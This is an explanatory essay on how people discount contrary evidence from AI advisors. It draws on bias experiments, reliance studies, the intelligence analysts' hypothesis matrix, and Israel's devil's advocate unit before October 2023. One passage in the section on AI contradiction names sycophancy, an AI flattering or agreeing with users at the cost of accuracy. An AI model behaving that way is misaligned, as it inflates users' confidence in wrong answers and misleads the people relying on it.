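# Designing AI advisors that make people take disconfirming evidence seriously

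## Why contrary evidence is discounted, and how to tell whether it was weighed

An AI advisor is a program that gives a person a recommendation, a prediction or a piece of evidence and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include symptom checkers, drug-safety alerts in hospital software and general chatbots. An advisor is most useful when it brings up something the person did not expect, but psychologists have found since at least the 1970s that people judge such material more harshly than material that suits them. Designers therefore have to consider how to present disconfirming evidence, which is evidence that is less likely if a person's or a model's current belief is true than if it is false.

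Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, staged a disagreement of this kind in an online experiment. Participants read a short description of a patient's symptoms, chose the most likely of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. A synthetic voice then recommended a different diagnosis and gave a reason, for instance that the symptoms began directly after a large meal, which is typical of that illness. Participants then chose again. They could err by keeping a wrong diagnosis or by giving up a right one because a machine disagreed.

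In that experiment the evidence contradicts the user, so the main danger is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, trust or weight evidence more when it fits what one already believes. In other cases the evidence contradicts the AI's conclusion. For example, a program might recommend treatment for pneumonia while a laboratory value in the same record points to something else. A user who has already accepted the recommendation is then prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough attention to evidence against it. The two biases need opposite remedies, because a display that makes people more willing to defer to the machine helps a stubborn user but harms a deferential one.

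### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a belief are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

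Suppose a person is 80% confident in a diagnosis, which is odds of 4 to 1. An AI advisor then points to a finding that is five times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. The likelihood ratio in favour of the diagnosis is 1/5, so the new odds are 4 × 1/5, or 0.8 to 1. The person's confidence should therefore fall to 0.8/1.8, or about 44%.

Discounting can be measured with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The evidence should shift the logarithm of the odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Someone who gives the evidence half that weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 1/5, about 0.45, giving odds of 1.8 to 1, or 64%. Having dropped from 80% to 64%, they can sincerely say they took the finding into account, but they still favour a diagnosis they would no longer favour if they had given the evidence its full weight.

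In practice, users have to estimate the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, and their estimate depends on how reliable the source seems. A well-founded belief is itself some reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. For example, a pharmacist who has safely filled the same prescription a thousand times may reasonably suspect that a new warning about it is a false alarm. Discounting contrary evidence therefore doesn't prove that someone is biased. A better test is whether they would have trusted the same evidence more if it had supported their belief.

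### Biased assimilation

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, ran an experiment close to that test. They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates, and gave each student two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other finding the opposite. The studies used different research methods, and which method went with which conclusion varied between students, so the merits of the methods could not explain a difference between the two groups. On a quality scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 1.5 on average and the other study −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. This tendency to credit evidence that agrees with one's view and find fault with equally good evidence that does not is called biased assimilation.

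The students first saw a card with only a study's result, and both camps reported shifting towards whatever it showed. After they read the study's method, the criticisms of it and the replies, supporters reported growing more favourable to the penalty and opponents less, whichever study they had just read. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) offers an explanation. In its two experiments, participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, produced more refutations of them and so judged them weaker. On this account, people do attend to contrary evidence, but they look for flaws in it. An AI advisor that gives fuller detail about a contrary finding may therefore also give people material for dismissing it.

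The claim that contrary evidence drives people further into their original view, which textbooks often draw from the 1979 study, has not held up well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, objected that every student saw the same mixed evidence, which left no control group. When they repeated the original design with 118 people online, they got nearly the same results as in 1979, including the lopsided ratings. They also assigned nearly 700 people at random to different combinations of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive studies. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less, and not detectably among opponents, but neither group moved away from the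 evidence. An earlier follow-up by Kuhn and Lao (1996), *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation occurs, but infrequently.

People can call a contrary study poor and still learn something from it. A user's complaints about an advisor's evidence therefore don't reliably show how that evidence affected them, and fear of backlash is a poor reason to withhold it.

Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, describes two explanations for this lopsidedness that call for different remedies. People who are biased because they want to reach a certain conclusion need a motive to be fair, while people who are biased because they fail to imagine that things could be otherwise need a procedure to follow. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two remedies using the death-penalty materials again. They told some participants to be as objective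 and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had supported the other side of the issue.

The appeal to fairness had no effect, and those participants were as lopsided as the students of 1979. Those who considered the opposite no longer rated studies that supported their views above studies that opposed them, and their views did not grow more extreme. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, also favoured considering the opposite. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across the two experiments. They also induced the strategy without instructions, through materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. An AI advisor can do this more easily than it can persuade users to follow a mental routine. The studies that participants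 read in the first experiment were invented, so it could measure whether people treated both sides alike but not whether they ended up closer to the truth.

### What people do when the contradiction comes from an AI

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 participants diagnose eight cases each, for a total of 648 trials. In each case, participants heard a scripted recommendation, which agreed with their first diagnosis half the time and contradicted it the other half. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the contradicted trials and 1.2% of the confirmed ones. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

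Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute participants' readiness to switch to automation bias and the lopsided changes in their confidence to confirmation bias. The case for confirmation bias is weaker. The figure of −0.09 is an average over two groups. Participants who kept their diagnosis became less sure of it, by 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points surer of their new diagnosis than they had been of the old one. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only trials in which people kept their first choice, the gap between agreement and contradiction remained. But people who kept their diagnosis despite a contradiction were presumably those who found it least convincing, so their small loss of confidence understates the effect of contradiction on the whole group. The study also used a convenience sample, mostly under 35, and vignettes that had not been clinically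 validated. The experiment does establish that agreement from a machine makes people surer of themselves. This is a hazard when both are wrong, and sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, would make such agreement routine.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured beliefs more finely, as probabilities, and knew the right answers. Their participants, 377 US residents, looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to report the chance that each person was over 21. A message from an "AI Assistant" then said that the person was more likely over 21 or more likely under 21, without giving a reason, and participants could revise their estimate. A possible $6 bonus depended on one of their estimates, chosen at random, so they had reason to report honestly.

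Participants kept their original estimate after seeing the AI's advice in 78.6% of the 60,252 pairs of estimates. Their estimates fell on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right in 76.3% of cases, so participants gave its advice too little weight in this task, and copying it would have improved their accuracy more than three times as much. Kovach and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights on the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, where 1 is full weight. They estimated a weight of 0.51 for the advice, close to the half-weight in the worked example above, and 0.78 for the participant's own first estimate.

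That average combines large and small changes. When the advice contradicted someone who was nearly certain, the estimate moved a long way, on average from 2.5% to 31.8% after an "over 21" message and from 97.6% to 77.6% after an "under 21" message. When it contradicted someone just on the other side of 50%, the estimate moved only about 8 points. Under Bayes' rule, the estimates near 50% should have moved more. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people over 21 and 30% of those under 21, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If its errors were independent of the participant's, that ratio should raise an estimate of 2.5% to less than 7%, and an estimate of 45% to 69%. By this standard, participants overreacted when they were nearly certain and underreacted when they were unsure. The overreaction may still have been sensible. Participants' first answers were right only 61.8% of the time, so they had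 little reason to be 97% sure, and they may have recognized this when the AI contradicted them.

A simpler rule predicted participants' average behaviour better than weighted Bayes did. According to this rule, people keep their estimate if it is already on the recommended side of 50%, and otherwise move it part of the way towards 50%. Someone who follows it responds to which side the AI recommends but ignores how strong the advice is as evidence. Consistent with this, showing an accuracy figure beside a bare recommendation was not enough to make people weigh it. Half the participants learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for each age group, but they updated much as the others did.

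In the diagnosis task, agreement raised confidence by nearly a full point. In the face task, once a participant put the chance of "over 21" above roughly 62%, an "over 21" message had no detectable effect on average, although there was plenty of room to move up. The difference might be due to the reasons given by the voice in the diagnosis task, which the face message lacked, or to the bonus or the different scales. Neither study varied these things, so it is safest to conclude that agreement can raise confidence, but may not always do so.

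### Who was right, and who prevailed

The experiment cannot show that the 45.7% who changed their diagnosis took the contradictions seriously, because the researchers scored none of the three diagnoses as correct. Some of those changes may have been corrections and others new errors. Telling them apart requires knowing who was right as well as whose view prevailed. The table below covers disagreements in which one party was right, and follows a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, as described in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

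| | The AI's answer prevailed | The person's first answer prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right, person wrong** | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance: the person ignored a good correction |
| **Person right, AI wrong** | Over-reliance: the person gave up a right answer | Correct self-reliance |

The rate at which people switch to the AI's answer combines switches that correct a mistake with switches that introduce one. Suppose people disagree with an AI in 100 cases, the AI is right in 60 and the person in 40, and people switch in 46. If 45 of the switches are to right answers and one is to a wrong answer, people finish with 84 right answers. If 20 are to right answers and 26 are to wrong ones, they finish with 34, fewer than the 40 they would have had without advice. The switch rate is 46% in both cases. Override rates, which hospitals use to track how often staff dismiss alerts,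 have the same defect because they combine correct and mistaken dismissals.

The better standard is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) stresses that this requires an ability to tell good advice from bad, which can't be measured by how often users agree with an AI. Measuring it requires knowing both how often people adopt the AI's answer when it is right and how often they resist it when it is wrong. A design has helped people weigh the advice only if it improves one of these rates without worsening the other. If it improves one at the expense of the other, it has changed how much people defer.

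People's accuracy can be a misleading sign of whether they weighed contrary evidence. In a experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI model that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both. Participants with the fullest display judged 66.9% of prices correctly, against 61.8% for those who saw only the verdict. But while they followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Mishra and colleagues calculate that this is almost exactly what would happen if people just agreed with the AI more. Agreeing more raises accuracy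 when the AI is right three times out of four, but the same display would have lowered accuracy with an AI that was wrong more often than right.

The experiment also shows how participants responded to evidence against the AI's own conclusion. In half the cases, the photographs and the specifications led the model to different verdicts, and showing participants this conflict did not change their decisions. Showing them that the two verdicts matched made them more likely to accept the advice. By design, the model was right equally often in both situations, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the conflict, but they were wrong to treat a match as a sign that the advice was correct.

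## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: the intelligence analyst's matrix

The car-price experiment showed that pointing out a conflict in the evidence does not by itself make people act on it. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with their analysts, and their best-known remedy is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), designed ACH to make analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations instead of collecting support for one. It has the same aim as telling people to consider the opposite, but it uses a written table instead of relying on a mental habit, and software could fill in or check that table.

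Structured analytic techniques are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. ACH is one, and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view, is another. They were optional in the United States until after two failures. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested partly on false intelligence about weapons. Some of that intelligence came from an informant code-named Curveball, who invented his account of working on biological weapons. Confirmation bias became a popular explanation for the Iraq error. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) recounts that a 2004 US law then made these techniques mandatory in intelligence production, and that other Western countries, including Britain, adopted similar reforms. A 2009 US government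 handbook called ACH highly effective for large amounts of data but cited no evidence for this.

### How the matrix works

The version of ACH that Mandel and colleagues tested has eight steps:

1. List all the hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work across each row, rating the item from −2 (highly inconsistent with the hypothesis) to 2 (highly consistent).
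4. Remove items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings in each column and ignore the positive ones. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the provisional favourite.
6. Check whether the conclusion would survive a different reading of a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future observations that would support or undermine them.

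Working across the rows keeps an analyst from thinking about one hypothesis at a time. Removing undiagnostic items discards evidence that seems to support a favoured hypothesis but fits its rivals equally well. Counting only the negative ratings keeps a hypothesis from ranking first just because someone has gathered a lot of evidence for it.

### Where the count and Bayes' rule disagree

Suppose an analyst has to decide whether a chemical plant makes fertiliser or weapons, and 90% of similar plants make fertiliser. Satellite pictures show large storage tanks, which are equally common at both kinds of plant, and armed guards, which are present at 20% of fertiliser plants and 60% of weapons plants.

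| | Fertiliser (90% at the start) | Weapons (10% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage tanks | Consistent (row removed) | Consistent (row removed) |
| Armed guards | Inconsistent (−1) | Consistent (not counted) |
| Inconsistency score | −1 | 0 |

The matrix favours the weapons hypothesis because none of the evidence counts against it. By Bayes' rule, the guards should lower the analyst's probability of fertiliser from 90% to 75%, since they are three times as likely if the plant makes weapons. Among 1,000 such plants, 900 make fertiliser and 180 of those have guards, while 100 make weapons and 60 of those have guards, so 180 of the 240 guarded plants make fertiliser. The analyst should therefore take the guards seriously but still consider fertiliser more likely. The matrix leaves out the initial 90% probability. An analyst could add it as a row, but the method doesn't include this step.

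The rule against counting support causes a different error, which Mandel and colleagues illustrate with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Only negative ratings count, so B wins by −1 to −2, although four items strongly favour A. The rule often distorts the result less than this, because evidence that favours one hypothesis tends to earn its rival a negative rating, which counts. The rule fails when the rival's rating is neutral, as most of B's are.

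Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a universal claim, as one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but can never prove it. But most intelligence questions concern particular cases, such as whether a certain country is building a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary report seldom settles them. The instructions also don't define "consistent". An analyst might take it to mean how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, or how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence, and the two probabilities can be very different.

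### Whether it reduces bias

ACH could be wrong in theory and still improve on what people do unaided. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported the first direct test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. The study was published again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The 24 participants worked for a research corporation, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. They read 60 items of evidence about the 1989 gun turret explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The three possible explanations were that a sailor rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction caused a spark, or that the gun captain planted a device. The evidence arrived in four batches. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but the whole set, in the researchers' judgment, favoured friction. After each batch, participants divided 100 points among the three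 explanations. Half the participants learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read, while the rest filled one in only at the end.

Participants rarely mistook the direction of the evidence, rating an item as pointing the opposite way from the researchers' rating in only 14 of 984 cases. Their bias was in how much weight they gave it. The more they favoured an explanation, the more strongly they rated later evidence for it. Among people without analyst experience, the correlation between confidence in an explanation and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Each subgroup had only five to seven people, so even the benefit to novices is uncertain. ACH also did not make people significantly more willing to abandon the explanation they had first favoured.

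People could already tell which hypothesis an item of evidence counted against, but they were biased in how much weight they gave it. An AI advisor that only labels evidence "for" or "against" would therefore tell them little new, and they could still discount the items they disliked.

Later tests have been less favourable to ACH. In an experiment Martha Whitesmith published in 2019, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived, according to *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020). Her participants worked on a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons, the kind of case that had led agencies to adopt such methods.

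### Whether it improves accuracy

The USS Iowa experiment could not show whether ACH brought people closer to the truth, because nobody has established what caused the explosion. Mandel and colleagues used a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, to take their scheduled half-day of ACH training either before or after the experiment. Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the local population. The analysts learned 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and language, and how common each was in every tribe. If the facts are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

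The ACH group's probability estimates were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the untrained group and 33 for random answers. The difference between the groups could be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit from ACH. ACH did help analysts recognize which facts were informative. Their ratings of the facts' usefulness had a correlation of 0.68 with a statistical measure of it, compared with 0.17 in the untrained group. But the ACH analysts who rated the facts best were hardly more accurate in their estimates than the rest of their group, whereas in the untrained group the analysts who rated the facts better were also more accurate.

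Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, looked for reasons in the same analysts' written work. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. The omission mattered because, on the figures the analysts received, someone who weighed all 12 facts perfectly but ignored the population shares would narrowly have chosen Acanda, which had an 8% chance of being the right tribe. The right tribe was picked by 36% of the ACH group and 33% of the untrained group.

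Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 judged the hypotheses by contrary evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, as most untrained analysts did. Adding up both sides was better than what they had been taught to do. The untrained analysts did not show the narrow thinking that ACH is meant to correct. All 25 of them considered all four tribes, and 14 drew a matrix like Heuer's without being told to.

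Dutch military analysts seem to behave similarly. When 62 analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses in ready-made matrices, about two-thirds balanced the evidence on both sides, and about a fifth relied on supporting evidence alone. Nine people judged by contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes, and were the least likely to change their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. The table's layout may also matter. Among 161 students and staff at a British university, a majority of those who saw Heuer's layout relied on supporting evidence alone, but most of those who saw hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns did not.

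### Corrections after the fact

Mandel and colleagues had more success correcting the analysts' answers afterwards. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the untrained group. The researchers replaced each set of answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35%. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original figure. Most of the gain from averaging came from combining the answers of just two or three analysts.

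These improvements look smaller when compared with some simple alternatives. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an average error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical corrected analyst's. Repeating the population shares and ignoring all 12 facts would have given 9.5, about the same as the pooled judgment of 50 analysts. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it did not do for random answers, so the analysts had extracted some information from the facts.

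An AI advisor could easily check that a user's probabilities add up, or collect colleagues' independent estimates before they discuss them. Both steps can limit the harm when people weigh contrary evidence badly, although neither corrects the weighing itself.

### The case for the matrix

A 2017 review by Coulthart concluded that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted because the studies behind it were small, often lacked a suitable control group and rarely measured accuracy. Early results were mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Folker, which Cheikes and colleagues describe, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

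A better defence is that the tribe problem was unlike real intelligence work. It gave analysts every hypothesis and exact figures for every fact, whereas ACH might be most useful for thinking of neglected hypotheses and sorting unclear reports. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. This does not fully answer the objection, because population shares decided the answer to the tribe problem, and in real work analysts often have no such figures to neglect.

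Karvetski and Mandel used more realistic conditions, asking 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case contained a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official-style reliability grades. Participants had already stated what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate what each person's own reading of the evidence implied. ACH included the starting probability, because the background check that supplied it had its own row in the matrix.

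ACH still brought no advantage. Both groups showed the familiar underweighting of evidence, and the matrix did not reduce it. Their probabilities averaged about 13 points from 50%, when their own readings of the evidence justified about 33. Three pairs of cases were mirror images, with the claims about gang members and street artists swapped. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points in the ACH group and 18 in the other, a small difference at the edge of statistical significance. ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered as likely to be false as true still moved their ratings about a third as much as one they considered certain. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured only whether people reasoned consistently.

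Karvetski, Mandel and a colleague found another problem in a separate 2020 experiment. ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. A table with one row per item encourages this mistake. The mistake would be a particular hazard with an AI advisor that gathers several documents repeating a single original report.

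Even if a matrix does not improve the analyst's first conclusion, it may still have some value as a record. A supervisor can see which alternatives the analyst considered and which items mattered, and colleagues can find the exact cell where they disagree. Dhami and colleagues doubt that this works well in practice. Only one of the 25 ACH analysts applied the rating scale consistently across all the evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. But a reader could discover those mismatches only because the matrices existed. The record is useful provided that someone checks it and does not take a completed table as proof of careful reasoning.

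### Language models and the matrix

Finished reports usually leave out the rival hypotheses and doubts about sources that shaped them. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools preserve these in a searchable log. Such a log would help an auditor only if it recorded the reasoning that actually led to the conclusion, rather than an explanation the model composed afterwards.

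According to UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed in April 2026 that an AI system had produced an entire intelligence report. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), one of several essays on the risks in the agency's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. Such hypotheses would affect an ACH matrix at the first step, since a model can add plausible columns much faster than an analyst can rule them out.

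Two other essays in the journal are relevant to what analysts give up when they delegate. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which policymakers rely on an agency to observe and interpret what they cannot examine firsthand. An analyst who lets a model interpret the evidence therefore delegates a task that policymakers have already delegated. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, but rarely cause immediately visible errors. A matrix that a model completes in seconds offers the same speed and legibility. Both essays are arguments from practitioners and do not establish how often analysts accept such output uncritically.

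*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the analyst involved. A language model extracts claims and evidence from documents and marks whether each item supports or attacks competing claims. The system also represents the assumption that connects a piece of evidence to a claim, so a user can accept a report as true and still dispute what follows from it. The model can only propose changes to the argument. The user decides whether to accept them and can override the model's marks. Vink and colleagues demonstrated the system on an intelligence scenario and ran a study with four experts from consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished the role of evidence in an argument from how much they trusted it, which depended on factors such as its source and age. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone reached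 better conclusions.

Most tests of the models themselves have examined how well they generate hypotheses, which form the column headings of the matrix. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compared language models with untrained people at forming hypotheses about a terrorist plot from ten documents, and scored them on the relevant facts they found and on how well their hypotheses matched an answer key. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 988 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and accident investigation, after removing the conclusions that human experts had reached. Another AI model judged the results and ranked three models' hypotheses above reference hypotheses drawn from the experts' documents. As with people, giving the models structured analytic procedures to follow did not reliably help, and the effects varied by model.

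No known controlled test has measured whether analysts judge more accurately when a language model fills in or challenges an ACH matrix. A model could plausibly correct some of the method's known faults by prompting the analyst for a starting probability, flagging reports that share a source, and pointing out when a conclusion contradicts the analyst's own ratings. It could also fill the cells with confidently stated errors that analysts miss.

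## Israel's devil's advocate unit before October 2023

A hypothesis matrix depends on each analyst to take the alternatives seriously. Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, also has a separate unit whose officers argue against the directorate's own assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The unit's head says he warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas, the Islamist group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation. Hamas took Israel by surprise when it attacked on 7 October, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251.

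### How the unit began and declined

Israel created the unit in response to the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria in October 1973. Aman had assumed that Arab states would not go to war until they could hope to defeat the Israeli army. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, quotes the scholar Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that many people inside Aman had warned of the danger but that its chief, Eli Zeira, ignored them.

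The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, considered Aman's dominance over intelligence assessment a primary cause. *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (Roll, 2025) recounts that the commission wanted the prime minister to have an intelligence adviser from outside the army, and analysts in the foreign ministry and the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, to reach their own conclusions. The Cipher Brief traces the devil's advocate unit to the commission.

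Kuperwasser (2007), a former head of Aman's research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* that the unit's officers were experienced, that other analysts respected them, and that their papers went directly to Aman's director and the main decision-makers. The unit could therefore bypass the managers whose work it criticised, but it still belonged to the directorate it was supposed to challenge. According to NIPP (2024), a US policy institute, the unit later had fewer officers and a lower-ranking commander, and had lost its relevance by October 2023.

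### The warnings of September 2023

The account of the four warnings comes from a letter that the unit's head, whom the press has not named, wrote on 3 December 2023. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 quoted it in January 2024, and The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* gives the details. The officer wrote that he had sent papers to all decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September. He made the same case in person at an annual strategic assessment session on 26 September and at a weekly debate before Aman's director the next day.

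The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The officer argued that Hamas had reasons to end the quiet, because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

The published extracts include no replies from the recipients, and Israel's posture did not visibly change. Around 28 September, when a series of protests at the Gaza border ended, the army reportedly withdrew some of the reinforcements it had sent there. In the week before the attack, intelligence officials still described Hamas as deterred.

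Official findings support the general picture but not this particular story. In February 2025 the army published parts of its internal review. According to Roll's summary, Aman's officers misread signs of an attack because they believed Hamas was deterred, and they did not use contrary evidence to challenge their assumptions. A month later Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published findings that it had largely failed to read the signals. Both organisations were investigating themselves, and as of June 2025 the government had not set up a national commission of inquiry.

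The army has also confirmed a different set of four warnings, easily confused with the unit's. The Jerusalem Post reports that Aman sent Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu four letters between March and July 2023 about how Israel's enemies viewed its internal divisions. Netanyahu's office replied that the letters mentioned Hamas only twice, both times to say it did not want to attack.

Accounts of what Netanyahu heard in September conflict. Ynet's investigation *השורות שנתניהו השמיט* ("The lines Netanyahu omitted", 2026) draws on what its reporters present as original government documents. In them, the head of Shin Bet calls the security situation grave and unfamiliar, and Netanyahu answers that the goal is calm. Netanyahu has told the state comptroller that he demanded the killing of Hamas's leaders and that the security chiefs refused. Leaked documents should be read with some caution because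 whoever releases them chooses which ones to release. The head of the devil's advocate unit also had an obvious interest in showing that he had been right.

### Whether anyone could have acted on them

The main defence of the recipients is that the warnings were too vague. The warnings reportedly predicted a confrontation "soon", which could have meant another exchange of rocket fire like those in previous years. The reasons given were developments every reader already knew about. Someone who believed every word would still not have known to expect several thousand fighters to cross the border in more than 100 places. *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* (Barnea, 2024) concludes that Israel had no concrete warning.

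Analysts at IDA, a US defence research institute, take the opposite view. They write that Aman had both strategic and tactical warning, and that junior analysts and border sentries raised the alarm repeatedly. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a warning. Strategic warning means knowing that a threat is growing, and tactical warning means knowing who will attack, where and when. The unit's papers gave only strategic warning, which is easier to obtain but much harder to act on.

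Hindsight also makes the papers look better than they could have looked at the time. Judging the unit fairly would require its whole record, including any papers about dangers that never materialised. Commanders had also recently experienced an apparent false alarm. According to some reports, Hamas had planned to attack at Passover in spring 2023 but called it off after noticing changes in the Israeli army's deployment. If so, the warning had helped prevent an attack, but it made later warnings less believable because no attack followed.

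This defence is weaker for the night before the attack. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports an army investigation's finding that Aman and the army's Southern Command received at least five signs that night, including the activation of dozens of SIM cards in Gaza. Officials found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened before. Citing newly cleared findings, Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026) add in *October 7* that rocket and anti-tank units were moving and that Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, had entered an emergency shelter.

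Explaining away warning signs one at a time can be a mistake even if each explanation is reasonable. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 1,000, and each of five signs is twice as likely before an attack as on other nights. One sign raises the chance to only 0.2%, but all five raise it to about 3% if they are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply to 32. That may be too low for a full mobilisation but is high enough to wake the troops at the border. The real signs were not independent, because a Hamas exercise could have produced several at once, so the combined ratio should be lower. The army reportedly put its air and naval forces on slightly higher alert, but it left its ground forces as they were to avoid tipping off Hamas.

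The September papers might have been more useful if they had listed observations that would count against the prevailing view, as the last step of the matrix method requires. Officers would then have had a reason, agreed in advance, to treat several such observations together as more than another exercise.

### The American attempt

The 1973 war had surprised American intelligence too. Within weeks William Colby, the director of central intelligence, told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that analysis needed an automatic challenge to the consensus. In a note on their early recommendations, Colby's staff predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but would argue over the details.

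In an early trial in January 1974, General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. By November the staff had interviewed current and former intelligence managers about making the role permanent, and most opposed it. Some said the working analysts should do the challenging, early in the drafting. Others said a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everybody knows he is acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct.

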